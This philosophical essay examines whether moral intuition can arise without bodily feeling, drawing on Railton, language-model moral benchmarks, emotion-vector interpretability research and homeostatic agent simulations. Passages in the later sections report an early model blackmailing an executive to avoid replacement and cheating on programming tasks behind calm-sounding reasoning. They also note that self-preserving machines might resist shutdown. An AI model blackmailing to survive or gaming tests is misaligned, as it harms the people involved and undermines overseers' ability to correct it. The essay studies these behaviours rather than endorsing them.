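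The dispute about motivation is partly verbal too. If everyone agreed that a patient sincerely says an act is wrong, gives good reasons and has no inclination to avoid it, an internalist who refused to call this a moral judgement would be disagreeing about the word "judgement". Leary's objection is factual, because she doubts that any patient fits this description. Roskies and Jasser also disagree about the facts. Roskies says that the patients do not seem to have trouble telling moral rules from conventions, while Jasser lists insensitivity to that difference among their symptoms.

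Whether Prinz or Kauppinen is right about emotion depends partly on empirical facts, unless they simply define "emotion" differently. Researchers would need to find out whether someone can be indignant when her brain represents no bodily change. To test the purely intellectual view, they would need to look for people who have no affective response to an act but still immediately and reliably see it as wrong. That view would have its best chance with a general claim, such as the one about punishing the innocent, and would face a much harder test with the footbridge case.

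## Models learned from human behaviour and language

Someone who sees at once that an act is wrong may be drawing on years of watching what other people want and what hurts them. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) argues that moral intuition grows out of this kind of learning, and that a machine could learn in much the same way without feeling anything. Language models, programs trained to predict text, allow a partial test of this idea because they produce quick moral verdicts and have no bodies.

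### Learning what other people want

Railton begins with an infant's need to predict what the people she depends on will do, which is hard without some idea of what they want and believe. By nine months, infants can infer a person's goal from their behaviour. By the end of their first year, they use clues in the situation to tell whether an action was intentional. In their second year, they try to help a stranger who is failing at a task, without encouragement or reward. Three- and four-year-olds question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, and give that as their reason.

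An infant may start by using her own mind as a guide to other people's, but this leads to mistakes because they want and know different things. To predict them better, she has to represent their goals and beliefs separately from her own. Railton compares this to an animal learning a map of its territory that isn't centred on its own position. Moral judgement needs a similar map, since a person has to know how much an act would matter to someone else, whether the agent intended it and whether to trust the agent. Railton thinks children can learn this with general abilities, given curiosity, plenty of experience and a provisional trust in their senses and in other people.

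On this account, an adult's moral intuition is a quick simulation. She runs an act through her model of people and situations, and the act seems wrong before she can say why. Railton supports this partly with informal polls of his students at the University of Michigan. In one case, the only way to stop a trolley is to beckon to a large man who can't see it coming, so that he steps onto the track and dies. Between 60% and 70% of students said one should not beckon, although nobody touches the man. In another, waving five workers off the track also lures a sixth person onto it, and 70% to 90% said one should wave.

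Most students also said they would trust a roommate less if he had pushed or beckoned the man, but not if he had waved or turned the switch. Turning the trolley onto the looping track, which is hard to explain by double effect, usually didn't reduce their trust either. Railton suspects that students partly ask themselves what kind of person would do such a thing. But they may instead distrust the roommate because they already think he did wrong, and a classroom poll can't show which judgement came first.

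### Giving other people's goals weight

A machine could go through similar steps. It would observe people and infer their goals and states of mind. Before acting, it would simulate several options and predict how each would affect the people involved. When comparing the options, it would value those people's goals for their own sake. Railton writes that such a system could simulate other people's states without "reliving the experience".

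Railton draws an analogy with language. Someone who reads the French line "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" may feel a pang of nostalgia. A program that feels nothing could still translate it as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" and avoid the clumsy "snows of previous years". It could learn to do this from large amounts of text, without anyone programming in a grammar. Railton asks whether similar learning could pick out harm, intention and trustworthiness from the way people treat each other.

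The analogy supports only part of the proposal. A translator has to represent the sentence correctly, but a machine that represents people's suffering correctly may still do nothing about it. Suppose a household robot gains 2 points by vacuuming now and correctly predicts that a sleeping nurse will lose 5 points because of the noise. If the robot gives her goals a weight of w, vacuuming is worth 2 − 5w, so it vacuums when w is 0 and waits when w is above 0.4. Its prediction is equally accurate in both cases, so better prediction alone would not make it considerate.

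Railton answers that exploiting people may benefit an individual, but a community whose members trust and help each other learns more. Intelligent machines would therefore have a reason to cooperate with people. The argument works best for people who have something to offer in return, and gives a machine much less reason to protect those who don't. Designers would probably have to make the machine give weight to those people's interests, or train it until it behaved as if it did. Some theorists go further and claim that a machine that can't be harmed can't care about anyone.

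### From text to a one-word verdict

Language models learn mostly from what people have written, whereas Railton's machine would also watch people and work with them. In the first stage of training, a model predicts what comes next in a passage, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal connections to reduce the error. This rewards the model for representing states of mind, because a character who feels guilty will act differently from one who feels wronged. In a later stage, people rate or compare the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers use this stage to produce a helpful assistant that avoids causing harm.

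A researcher can describe the footbridge case to a language model and ask for a one-word answer. The model converts the description into lists of numbers, which pass through a series of layers, and the last layer assigns a probability to each possible next word. If "no" is the most probable, that is usually the answer. The model answers quickly and writes out no reasoning first, so its answer resembles a moral intuition, at least from the outside, whether or not anything comes to mind.

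Delphi, a 2021 system built to judge situations described in ordinary language, and GPT-3.5 are now mainly of historical interest, but one result with GPT-3.5 bears directly on the role of the body. *A moral Turing test* reports that two versions of GPT-3.5 reproduced the difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas, using scenarios from Greene's research. A program can evidently reproduce this pattern without a bodily response such as a racing heart. Greene's emotional explanation may still be right about people, since the programs learned from human writing, which includes many discussions of trolley problems.

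Researchers disagree about how closely newer models match people. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a comparison of models' answers with existing judgments from a nationally representative sample of Americans on 116 short moral scenarios. Within each company's range, the larger and more capable models were further from the human answers, though an answer that differs from the average American's is not necessarily wrong. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), however, cites earlier work in which larger models matched people's moral and political values more closely. The two findings may concern different models and questions.

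Sensitivity to wording is a clearer fault. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' verdicts. They conclude that earlier claims about the models' moral judgements do not hold up, because the way researchers presented the options had biased the answers. Such labels are morally irrelevant, so a process that responds to them fails one of the requirements for a substitute.

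### A bias towards doing nothing

Models also tend to favour inaction. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares them with people. According to the preprint, the first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the greater good. When a moral rule conflicted with costs and benefits, they favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A second study, with 490 people, found this stronger preference for inaction again. It also found that every model except GPT-4o, unlike people, tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases persisted in more realistic dilemmas.

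A preference for inaction is hard to tell from a preference for one of the outcomes. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, therefore wrote two versions of each dilemma. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the model must say whether the driver should tell him to kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the model must say whether the driver should stop him. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer yes to the first and no to the second. Answering no both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second.

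Lee and colleagues put 218 such pairs to eight models, which had to answer yes or no without giving reasons.

| Model | No to both versions | Yes to both versions | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
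| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

A model that answered at random would say yes to both versions as often as no to both. Seven of the eight said no to both far more often, so their inconsistency is not just noise. In the three model families with two sizes, the larger model was less biased towards no. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least of this bias, but it leaned the other way and often recommended intervening in both versions.

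These figures overstate how often the problem would arise in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas on which simulated adherents of five moral theories disagreed, and the average rate of double refusal was about 30% on those, compared with 12% on the ones they left out. None of the eight models was among the most capable available in October 2026, but the researchers also tested five frontier models and again found more bias on the chosen dilemmas. The results are also harder to interpret because inaction always required the answer "no". A model that favours that word would look biased towards inaction, and Cheung and colleagues' findings make such a preference a real possibility.

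Some kinds of reasoning reduced the bias. When Lee and colleagues told the models to think step by step before answering, or to state a general principle and then apply it, double refusals became less common on average, though double approvals became more common. But when the models had to give a provisional answer and then argue against it, double refusals increased. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reasoning then tends to rationalise the first answer. Haidt made much the same claim about people, whose first answer he described as a flash of affect.

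### Emotion concepts inside a language model

The tests so far concern answers, not what produces them. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They made a list of 171 words for emotions and had the model write 12 short stories about each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in all. They then fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. For each emotion, they calculated:

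emotion vector = average activation in stories about that emotion − average activation across all the emotions

The subtraction removes what the stories have in common. The researchers also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral dialogues. The result for "afraid", for example, is a direction in the model's activations, and researchers can measure how far the model's state lies along it at any moment.

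The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, the "afraid" vector became more active as the stated dose rose to a dangerous level. The "angry" vector became active when a user asked for help getting young, poorer people with high-spending habits to use a product more. The second case comes closest to what a bodily marker is supposed to do, because the vector's activation accompanied a morally relevant feature the user had not pointed out.

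To test whether the vectors affected the model's choices, Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and converted the results into Elo scores, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374 and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The more active the "blissful" vector was while the model read about an activity, the higher that activity tended to score (a correlation of 0.71). For the "hostile" vector, the correlation was −0.74.

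The researchers then steered the model by adding a vector to its activations while it read about half of the activities, leaving the other half alone. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if two activities were otherwise evenly matched, the model would choose the steered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and about 15% of the time with "hostile".

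Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes a test in which the model manages email for a fictional company. The model learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive responsible for the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised this to 72%, while steering the opposite way reduced it to 0%. Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail. On Damasio's account, the loss of an unpleasant bodily signal can likewise make people act rashly.

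Strengthening "desperate" also made the model cheat more often on programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. A calm tone therefore doesn't show that such a state is absent, just as a steady heart rate doesn't show that a person has no marker.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and state that they do not imply subjective experience. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* compares this use of "emotion" with the use of "memory" for a laptop, which stores information but does not remember as people do. The study therefore can't establish whether moral intuition is possible without felt affect, but it does show that an internal representation of an emotion can change what a system chooses and does without acting through a body.

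The "afraid" vector makes words about trembling more likely, and the "sad" vector does the same for words about tears, so these representations include some information about bodies. A defender of Damasio might therefore call them an as-if loop. But the model has learned how people describe trembling, and it has no body of its own whose changes it could represent. If knowing how people write about bodily states counts as having a marker, almost any system that understands stories has markers, and Damasio's hypothesis is no longer much of a claim about the body.

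The experiments also don't show whether the vectors affect moral judgement as well as conduct. A model steered towards desperation might use blackmail while still judging it wrong, just as some patients with vmPFC damage seem to know the rules they break. Researchers could test this by strengthening or weakening the "guilty" or "nervous" vector and asking the model for verdicts on the footbridge case and on abandoning the baby. If its conduct changed but its verdicts didn't, the vectors would substitute only for the marker's effect on action.

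### Replications and criticism

Outside researchers can't repeat the steering in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic doesn't release the model's internal numbers. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied the same method to Gemma 2 27B, an openly available Google model that has had only the first stage of training. He used 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In both models, the vectors differed mainly by how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion was. This difference had a correlation with human ratings of 0.72 in Gemma and 0.81 in Claude. The distinction between intense and mild emotions appeared in Gemma only under some conditions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

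The organisation of the vectors is thus not unique to Claude or to models trained as assistants. It is also less impressive than it may sound, because much of it was already present in the fixed list of numbers that Gemma assigns to each word before any processing. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected simple word representations to show something similar. Hollowell did not test the important claim that the vectors influence behaviour.

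*Gemotions*, an unofficial and apparently unreviewed project, repeated the blackmail test on Gemma 4 31B, with 100 runs in each condition. The model blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs without steering, 89% with desperation added, 82% with calm added and 91% with calm subtracted. All three changes are in the expected direction, but even the largest gap, between 82% and 91%, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 86% starting rate also left little room for an increase. The evidence for a large effect on conduct therefore still comes mainly from Anthropic's study of its own model.

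The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross accept that an emotion needs neither a body nor conscious feeling, but they object that an emotion does more than influence what someone says or chooses. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to flee, and these changes last for a while. A language model performs the same fixed sequence of calculations however active its "afraid" vector is. They also note that human brains show no single, consistent pattern for each emotion, so a consistent vector looks to them more like a learned concept of fear than fear itself.

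This is a good reason not to call the vectors emotions. The sequence of calculations is fixed, but the weight the model gives to each part of a passage depends on its activations, so an emotion vector could in principle change which parts affect the answer. Researchers could measure whether it does. In any case, a functional substitute for a bodily marker doesn't have to be an emotion. It has to favour or disfavour options quickly and for morally relevant reasons, and steering is much better evidence that the vectors influence options than that they do so for those reasons.

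### Borrowed intuitions

Suppose a language model immediately condemns pushing the man. The people who wrote its training text may have condemned it because the thought made their stomachs tighten, and the people who rated the model's answers had bodies too. On this objection, the model's intuitions derive from people with bodily markers, so its verdict does not show that moral intuition can arise without such markers.

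*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that a model that compresses human text may take over the relations among fear, anger and shame without having any emotional life of its own. Steering the model with emotion vectors does not refute this, because strengthening a concept used to predict text will naturally change the text. For example, a model steered towards "desperate" produces what a desperate character would do. Evidence of the model's own affect would have to come from states that track its own history and circumstances and that human concepts of emotion don't fully explain.

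The objection is a strong account of where the model's verdicts come from, but it doesn't settle what the model needs to produce them now. A person can use a map without walking the paths its surveyors walked. Children also take many of their moral views from other people. A child who infers a rule from what adults object to may never share the feeling behind their objections, but the verdict she reaches is still her own. If depending on other people's bodies disqualified an intuition, many human intuitions would be disqualified too.

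A system can learn from people without borrowing their moral verdicts. To avoid hurting people, it has to learn what hurts them, and much of that concerns their bodies. Railton's machine would learn that a slap is painful and that the person slapped wants it to stop, and would reach its own verdict by giving weight to those facts. A language model's training mixes such facts with millions of moral opinions. To separate their effects, researchers could remove the moral opinions from the training text, keep the descriptions of pain and fear, and see whether a model trained on that text still objected to cruelty. A developer would still have to give the model some reason to count pain as bad.

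A model's reliance on human reactions matters most in cases where none have been recorded. A person who encounters a kind of harm that nobody has described may notice that it upsets her and form a new intuition. A language model can extend what it has learned to the new case, and may do so well, but it has no distress of its own to signal a mistake, so someone else has to notice and correct it. Training can also add errors that were not in the human judgements, as suggested by the models' tendency to answer "no", which people did not share.

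The success of such a model provides little evidence about whether beings without bodies could have developed morality in the first place, because every language model tested so far was trained on text written by people who could be hurt.

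## Artificial bodily needs

A language model has no body that could be harmed. Some researchers, including Damasio, see this as a reason to doubt that it could care about anyone, and they propose giving machines needs of their own. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, point out that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open whose goals they are. They argue that an intelligent machine should aim above all to preserve itself. Living things preserve themselves through homeostasis, which keeps the body's state within limits compatible with life. A similar process might give a machine motivation and a way to evaluate its own behaviour, much as feelings do for animals.

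Giving a machine artificial bodily needs differs from the other substitutes because it keeps the bodily marker and replaces only the living body. A draining battery or a torn sensor is a real change in the machine's condition. If the machine registers that change and the change counts against an option, the machine has a bodily marker. If this proposal succeeded, it would show that the body need not be alive, but not that moral intuition can do without bodily markers.

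### One variable and its limits

The machine needs a body it can lose, sensors that measure the body's condition, and a drive to keep that condition within bounds. Man and Damasio suggest using soft robotics, the design of robots from flexible materials, and cite work on electronic skin that detects and locates damage.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning turns the idea into a control loop. In one simulation by Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man, the agent's ideal energy level is 0. Each time step uses 0.003 units of energy and a meal adds 0.1. The drive D is the square of the energy level, so it grows faster the further the agent gets from 0. After each action, the agent receives:

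reward = 100 × (D before the action − D after it)

The rewards for eating then depend on how hungry the agent is.

| Energy before | Reward for eating | Reward for not eating |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +8.8 | −0.3 |
| −0.1 | +1.0 | −0.06 |
| +0.1 | −2.9 | +0.06 |

The same meal is worth almost nine times as much to the hungriest agent as to the slightly hungry one, and it is bad for the agent that has already eaten too much. The programmer does not have to assign a value to food. In this limited sense, events matter to the agent because of how they affect its body.

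However, nothing in this loop concerns anyone else, so the agent would eat the last meal in front of a starving companion. Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, describes a version meant to address this. The machine would treat certain internal variables as its "integrity" or "health", which undesired actions would upset and good actions would stabilise. But lying does not drain a machine's battery, so designers would have to decide which actions upset the variables. The moral verdicts would then come from the designers, and the artificial body would only deliver the reward.

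### The argument from sociopathy

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing antisocial robots*, argue that machines need vulnerability to keep them from harming people. Man and Damasio were among the ten researchers. Their argument has roughly six steps:

1. Increasingly powerful machines may make harmful decisions that nobody can reverse.
2. Machines need empathy to prevent this.
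3. Work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising emotions and acting sympathetically, and has neglected affect.
4. People who understand others' pain but do not share it can be sociopathic, so machines with only these abilities will tend to behave in the same way.
5. To share someone's pain, a machine must be able to come to harm itself.
6. Protecting people therefore requires machines that are artificially vulnerable and fully empathic.

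The fourth step relies on an analogy with people, which the evidence on psychopathy supports only in part. The studies of psychopathic traits suggested that people can know what is acceptable without caring much about it, so the analogy gives more reason to worry about how a machine would act than about its moral judgments.

The analogy is also a problem for the fifth step. People with psychopathy have bodies that get hungry, feel pain and will die, yet many of them don't care about others. Vulnerability is therefore not enough, so the argument depends on shared affect. Crable notes that sociopaths at least fear repercussions for themselves, whereas current AI does not. That fear may restrain them, but their desire for money, comfort and status gives them reasons to exploit people. A machine with no wants of its own would lack both that restraint and those reasons, though it could still do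 harm while pursuing a goal someone had given it.

A lack of feeling also does not explain why a language model behaves badly on one occasion and well on another. Crable describes research by Roshni Lulla, who finds it easy to prompt language models into callous and manipulative personas. Lulla also reports that giving a model a few wrong answers to trivia questions can lead it to make racist remarks and talk about killing people. On the argument's assumptions, the model also felt nothing before it received the wrong answers, so its lack of feeling could explain why nothing stopped the change but not what caused it.

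Railton would deny that shared affect is needed at all, since his machine cooperates under shared norms without feeling anything. Simulations of agents with artificial needs help show which claims each side can justify.

### Sharing food in a simulation

Brown capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh will share food when only one of them can reach it. Yoshida and Man built a minimal version of this situation in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) and extended the work in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025).

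One agent, the Possessor, has food. At each step it either eats or passes the food to the other agent, the Partner, which can do nothing. Each agent's energy is high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. The game ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

The Possessor learned by trial and error under four conditions. In two of them, Yoshida and Man coupled the agents by adding half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own:

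D = D of the Possessor + 0.5 × D of the Partner

| Condition | Possessor observes the Partner's energy | Partner's need adds to the Possessor's drive | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely to share |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely to share |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | To share often, whether or not the Partner was low |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | To share mainly when the Partner was low |

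The coupling, not the Partner's need alone, produced the helping. In this game, low energy adds about 2.94 to an agent's drive. A Possessor with high energy is certain to stay high if it eats, but has a 10% chance of becoming low if it passes the food, which raises its drive by about 0.29 on average. Without coupling, nothing offsets that increase, however hungry the Partner is and however clearly the Possessor can see it. With coupling, the Possessor gains half of 2.94, or 1.47, from feeding a hungry Partner. Considering only the next step, any coupling weight above 0.1 would have been enough.

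Observing the Partner's energy was still useful once the agents were coupled. A Possessor that couldn't observe it kept the Partner supplied by giving it more food than it needed, while one that could was better at giving food when the Partner's energy was low.

### Reading need from expressions

People can't read each other's energy levels directly, so Yoshida and Man also tested agents that had to infer them. Each agent's energy produced an "expression", a list of five numbers that the other agent could see. Both agents produced expressions in the same way, so the Possessor could learn what its own expressions meant and use that to interpret the Partner's.

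In this version, the Possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five positions and carry it to the Partner at the other end. A Partner that started at the ideal energy level and never ate would last about 333 steps. With cognitive empathy alone, the agents survived for an average of about 350 steps, which suggests that the Possessor usually let the Partner starve. With affective empathy, they survived for about 2,150 steps, and with full empathy, for 2,600 to 2,800.

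Coupled agents did less well when they had not learned to interpret expressions, but they still survived an average of 1,100 to 1,600 steps. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and say it needs further study. The method also depends on the two agents having the same expressions, so a robot whose only need is electricity would learn little from its own body about what a grieving person's face means.

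### Cutting the connection

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the comparison with a simpler agent that he specified by hand so that he could examine each calculation. The agent plans ahead and chooses the actions that it predicts will lead to its own best internal state. In the main test, it must collect food at one end of a corridor and carry it past a hazard to a partner at the other end.

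Only coupled agents helped. They delivered the food at step 9 of 18, which raised the partner's final energy from 0.02 to 0.27 and lowered their own from 0.745 to 0.605. The agent stopped helping when Sanyal switched off the coupling and left everything else intact. It also stopped when he fed the coupling an incorrect signal about the partner's energy, so helping depended on the signal being accurate. The simulation contains no chance events, so these figures are exact for this agent but don't show how other agents would vary.

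Sanyal acknowledges that the result of the comparison with mere observation was inevitable, because without the coupling, information about the partner cannot affect the agent's choices. He does not claim that the agent has empathy or consciousness.

### What the coupling amounts to

In Yoshida and Man's simulations, an agent earns reward by reducing its drive. Once half of the Partner's drive is part of its own, the reward formula becomes:

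reward = 100 × (fall in own D) + 50 × (fall in the Partner's D)

A programmer could write the same formula without using the idea of homeostasis, just to make an agent value its partner's welfare. The household robot that waited for the nurse to wake up also gave weight to someone else's interests, and it had no bodily needs. These results therefore support the claim that a machine needs to give weight to other people's states, but not the claim that it needs a vulnerable body to do so, and Railton could accept all of the results.

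Sanyal argues that his coupling is not simply a social reward, because the partner's distress disturbs the agent's own regulation and the planner scores only the agent's predicted internal state. But one of the four quantities in that score is the agent's distress with the partner's added in. The partner's need is therefore part of what the agent tries to minimise, so the coupling differs less from a social reward than he suggests.

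A body might still be a practical way to give moral intuitions their weight. Suppose a robot drops whatever it is doing when its own arm overheats. If a child's burn triggered the same response, the robot would react quickly and without working through the consequences, as bodily markers are supposed to make people do.

However, a coupled robot would register distress as a reason to stop even when nobody is being wronged, as when a child cries during a vaccination or a thief is upset at being arrested. It would also have trouble reproducing the usual verdict on the footbridge case. If it counted everyone's distress equally, it would favour pushing the one person off the bridge to save the five on the track. To object to the push as most people do, it would need something else, such as a rule against using people or a stronger response to harm that it causes than to other harm.

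### When self-preservation competes with concern

A machine designed to stay intact may have to choose between its own needs and those of others. In Yoshida and Man's reward formula, the partner's needs count for half as much as the agent's own. An agent holding a meal would therefore eat it if both were equally starved, and would pass it on only if its partner were about twice as far below the ideal energy level, even ignoring the effort of carrying the food.

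Giving more weight to a partner's distress does not always make an agent help. Sanyal tried several weights, up to counting the partner's distress as much as the agent's own. Agents helped at every weight he tried above zero when living and moving used little energy, but none helped at any weight when these used more energy. His results do not show whether the agents that failed to help put themselves first or could not have completed a rescue in time.

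Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), again including Damasio, argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that self-preservation can itself lead to concern for others. They start with an agent that can suffer damage and reach a state from which it can't recover. To avoid that state for as long as possible, the agent should keep many options open and retain control over what happens next. They call this empowerment. Other agents can add to its options or remove them, so it has a reason to keep them capable of acting. It may also begin to treat reliable partners as part of itself, because it can predict and coordinate with them much as it does with its own limbs.

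The simulations they cite as support also count against them. Yoshida and Man's agents were vulnerable and could starve, yet they did not care for each other until the researchers added the coupling. In the food-sharing game, this might be because the hungry Partner had nothing to offer in return. But in a third simulation, both agents moved around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Uncoupled agents still didn't learn to help.

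Christov-Moore and colleagues could reply that their argument concerns long-term planning. For the agents in the field, a reward 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of an immediate one. Each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, so saving a partner in order to be rescued later was worth almost nothing to them. Agents that planned further ahead might have learned to cooperate.

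Even then, their concern would depend on what the other agent could do for them. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe actions that preserve others' capacities as "instrumentally valuable", and a dying patient may have no capacities left that are useful to a robot. Railton's argument from cooperation has the same gap. Treating others as part of oneself might fill it, but a robot that treats only those it can predict and coordinate with this way might exclude a confused or frightened stranger.

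Coupled agents can also relieve their own distress without helping anyone. If a robot suffers when it sees a pained expression, it can help the person, but it can also leave the room, turn off its camera or get the person to smile. Yoshida and Man's agents had no such options. People sometimes avoid distressing sights, and a machine that could alter its own sensors could do so even more easily.

Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that a machine motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They answer that a powerful machine with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction because it shares people's priorities. That is possible, but the early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes resorted to blackmail when it faced replacement, even though it had no body to protect. Deliberately adding a drive for self-preservation seems unlikely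 to make this behavior less common, unless the machine's concern for people reliably outweighs that drive.

### Whether regulation is feeling

A machine could pass food to its partner, protect itself from damage and still feel nothing. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) notes that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, already restores its homeostasis when it returns to its charging station, but few people would conclude that it feels anything when its battery is low. The paper proposes adding an artificial counterpart to the insula, which would classify the robot's bodily states as positive or negative and pass the result to other processes. This would give the robot something like Damasio's body map, but a sceptic can say that it would only track the robot's states in more detail than a battery indicator does, without making the robot feel them.

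Damasio's own theory supports part of that objection. In the Nautilus interview *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), he says that bacteria regulate themselves without knowing what they are doing. They have no nervous system with which to represent the state of their bodies. On his account, then, self-regulation is not enough for feeling, even in a living thing.

He also thinks being alive makes a difference. AI devices "are not living", he says in the interview, and a computer is not at risk of dying as long as it has electricity. A person gets hungry and thirsty, grows, declines and dies. As evidence that consciousness depends on the body, he cites patients who lost consciousness completely. All of them had damage to the brainstem, which receives signals from the heart, lungs and gut. Large injuries to the cortex also impair consciousness, but not in the same way. According to IAI's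 *Consciousness begins with feeling, not thinking*, he and the neuroscientist Hanna Damasio hold that consciousness requires feelings.

The brainstem evidence shows what human consciousness requires, but not that only living tissue could serve the same function. Damasio himself allows that a vulnerable machine might develop consciousness, though it would be unlike ours.

Engineers could also make a machine's vulnerability more like an animal's. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest sensors that become less accurate as damage accumulates, motors that weaken, and states from which the machine can't recover. When Nautilus asked Damasio whether a robot could be vulnerable to decay, he said it could. A critic might reply that nothing is really at stake for a robot that an engineer could restore from a copy. But an animal can feel pain from an injury that a vet could cure, so it isn't clear why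 being repairable would stop a robot from feeling.

We don't have to settle this to decide whether such a machine could act on moral considerations. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that moral agency does not require consciousness. On their view, a system can be a moral agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without outside prompting, can learn new ways to respond, and can cause moral good or harm. They separate moral agency from moral responsibility, so they can call a machine's action morally bad without blaming the machine. Their conditions don't require the system to recognise that an act is wrong, so their argument supports moral action without consciousness better than it supports moral intuition without consciousness.

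Damasio disagrees about caring, saying in the Nautilus interview that only a conscious mind can care or not care, and that someone who wasn't conscious wouldn't know whether she cared. If caring means feeling concern, he is surely right. But caring can also mean reliably noticing what hurts people and acting to prevent it, even when doing so leaves one worse off. An unconscious machine might do this without knowing it, and the people it protected would be just as safe.

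## What would make an unfelt intuition reliable

Machines that feel nothing and people who judge without bodily markers can protect others only if they are usually right about what would wrong someone. To find out whether they are reliable, we need a way to tell which of their verdicts are correct. Ethics has no test comparable to a blood test in medicine, and philosophers disagree about what makes a verdict correct.

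Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, suggests starting from what rival moral theories have in common. Most of them hold that moral judgements should be impartial, general, consistent and independent of authority, should guide action, and should take account of harm and benefit to everyone affected. Researchers can check for some of these features without first deciding whether utilitarianism is true, though each check catches only certain errors.

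### Agreement with a community

The easiest check is to compare someone's verdicts with most other people's, as the Korean study of heartbeat counting did. Agreement is good evidence that a person or a program has learned a community's morality, but much weaker evidence that the verdicts are correct.

Suppose a community answers 100 yes-or-no moral questions and gets 80 right. A learner agrees with the community on 95 of the 100. Since there are only two possible answers, each of the five disagreements either corrects one of the community's mistakes or adds a new one.

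| Disagreements that correct a mistake | Disagreements that add a mistake | Learner's correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 75 |
| 1 | 4 | 77 |
| 2 | 3 | 79 |
| 3 | 2 | 81 |
| 4 | 1 | 83 |
| 5 | 0 | 85 |

The learner's accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 85%, although its agreement score is 95% in every row. If the disagreements were random slips, one of the five would correct a mistake on average, and the learner would be more accurate than its teachers only about 5% of the time. A learner that agreed with them on all 100 questions would be right on exactly 80, as they were. A learner can therefore improve on its teachers only by disagreeing with them, but every disagreement lowers its agreement score.

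Railton describes "independent vegetarians", children who from about the age of six refuse meat although their families eat it. They cite animal suffering more often than children from vegetarian families do. If we judge their intuitions by agreement with their families, they are mistaken. But whether they have made a mistake or corrected one depends on how much animals matter morally.

A learner that copies its teachers can sometimes become more accurate than they are. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes an experiment in which Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A model applies a clinician's usual policy without the clinician's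 tendency to judge the same case differently on different days.

A program trained on the moral judgements of tired and distracted people might improve on them in the same way, but it would keep any bias they shared. And Goldberg could only tell that his models had improved because he had an independent diagnosis for every patient.

### Consistency and irrelevant features

Inconsistency reveals some errors without an independent diagnosis. If two descriptions of a situation are equivalent, the same answer is correct for both, so someone who says yes to one and no to the other has given one right answer and one wrong one. Suppose a program contradicts itself on 30% of such pairs. Half of its answers to those pairs are wrong, so its accuracy across all the pairs can't be higher than 85%, whichever moral theory is true.

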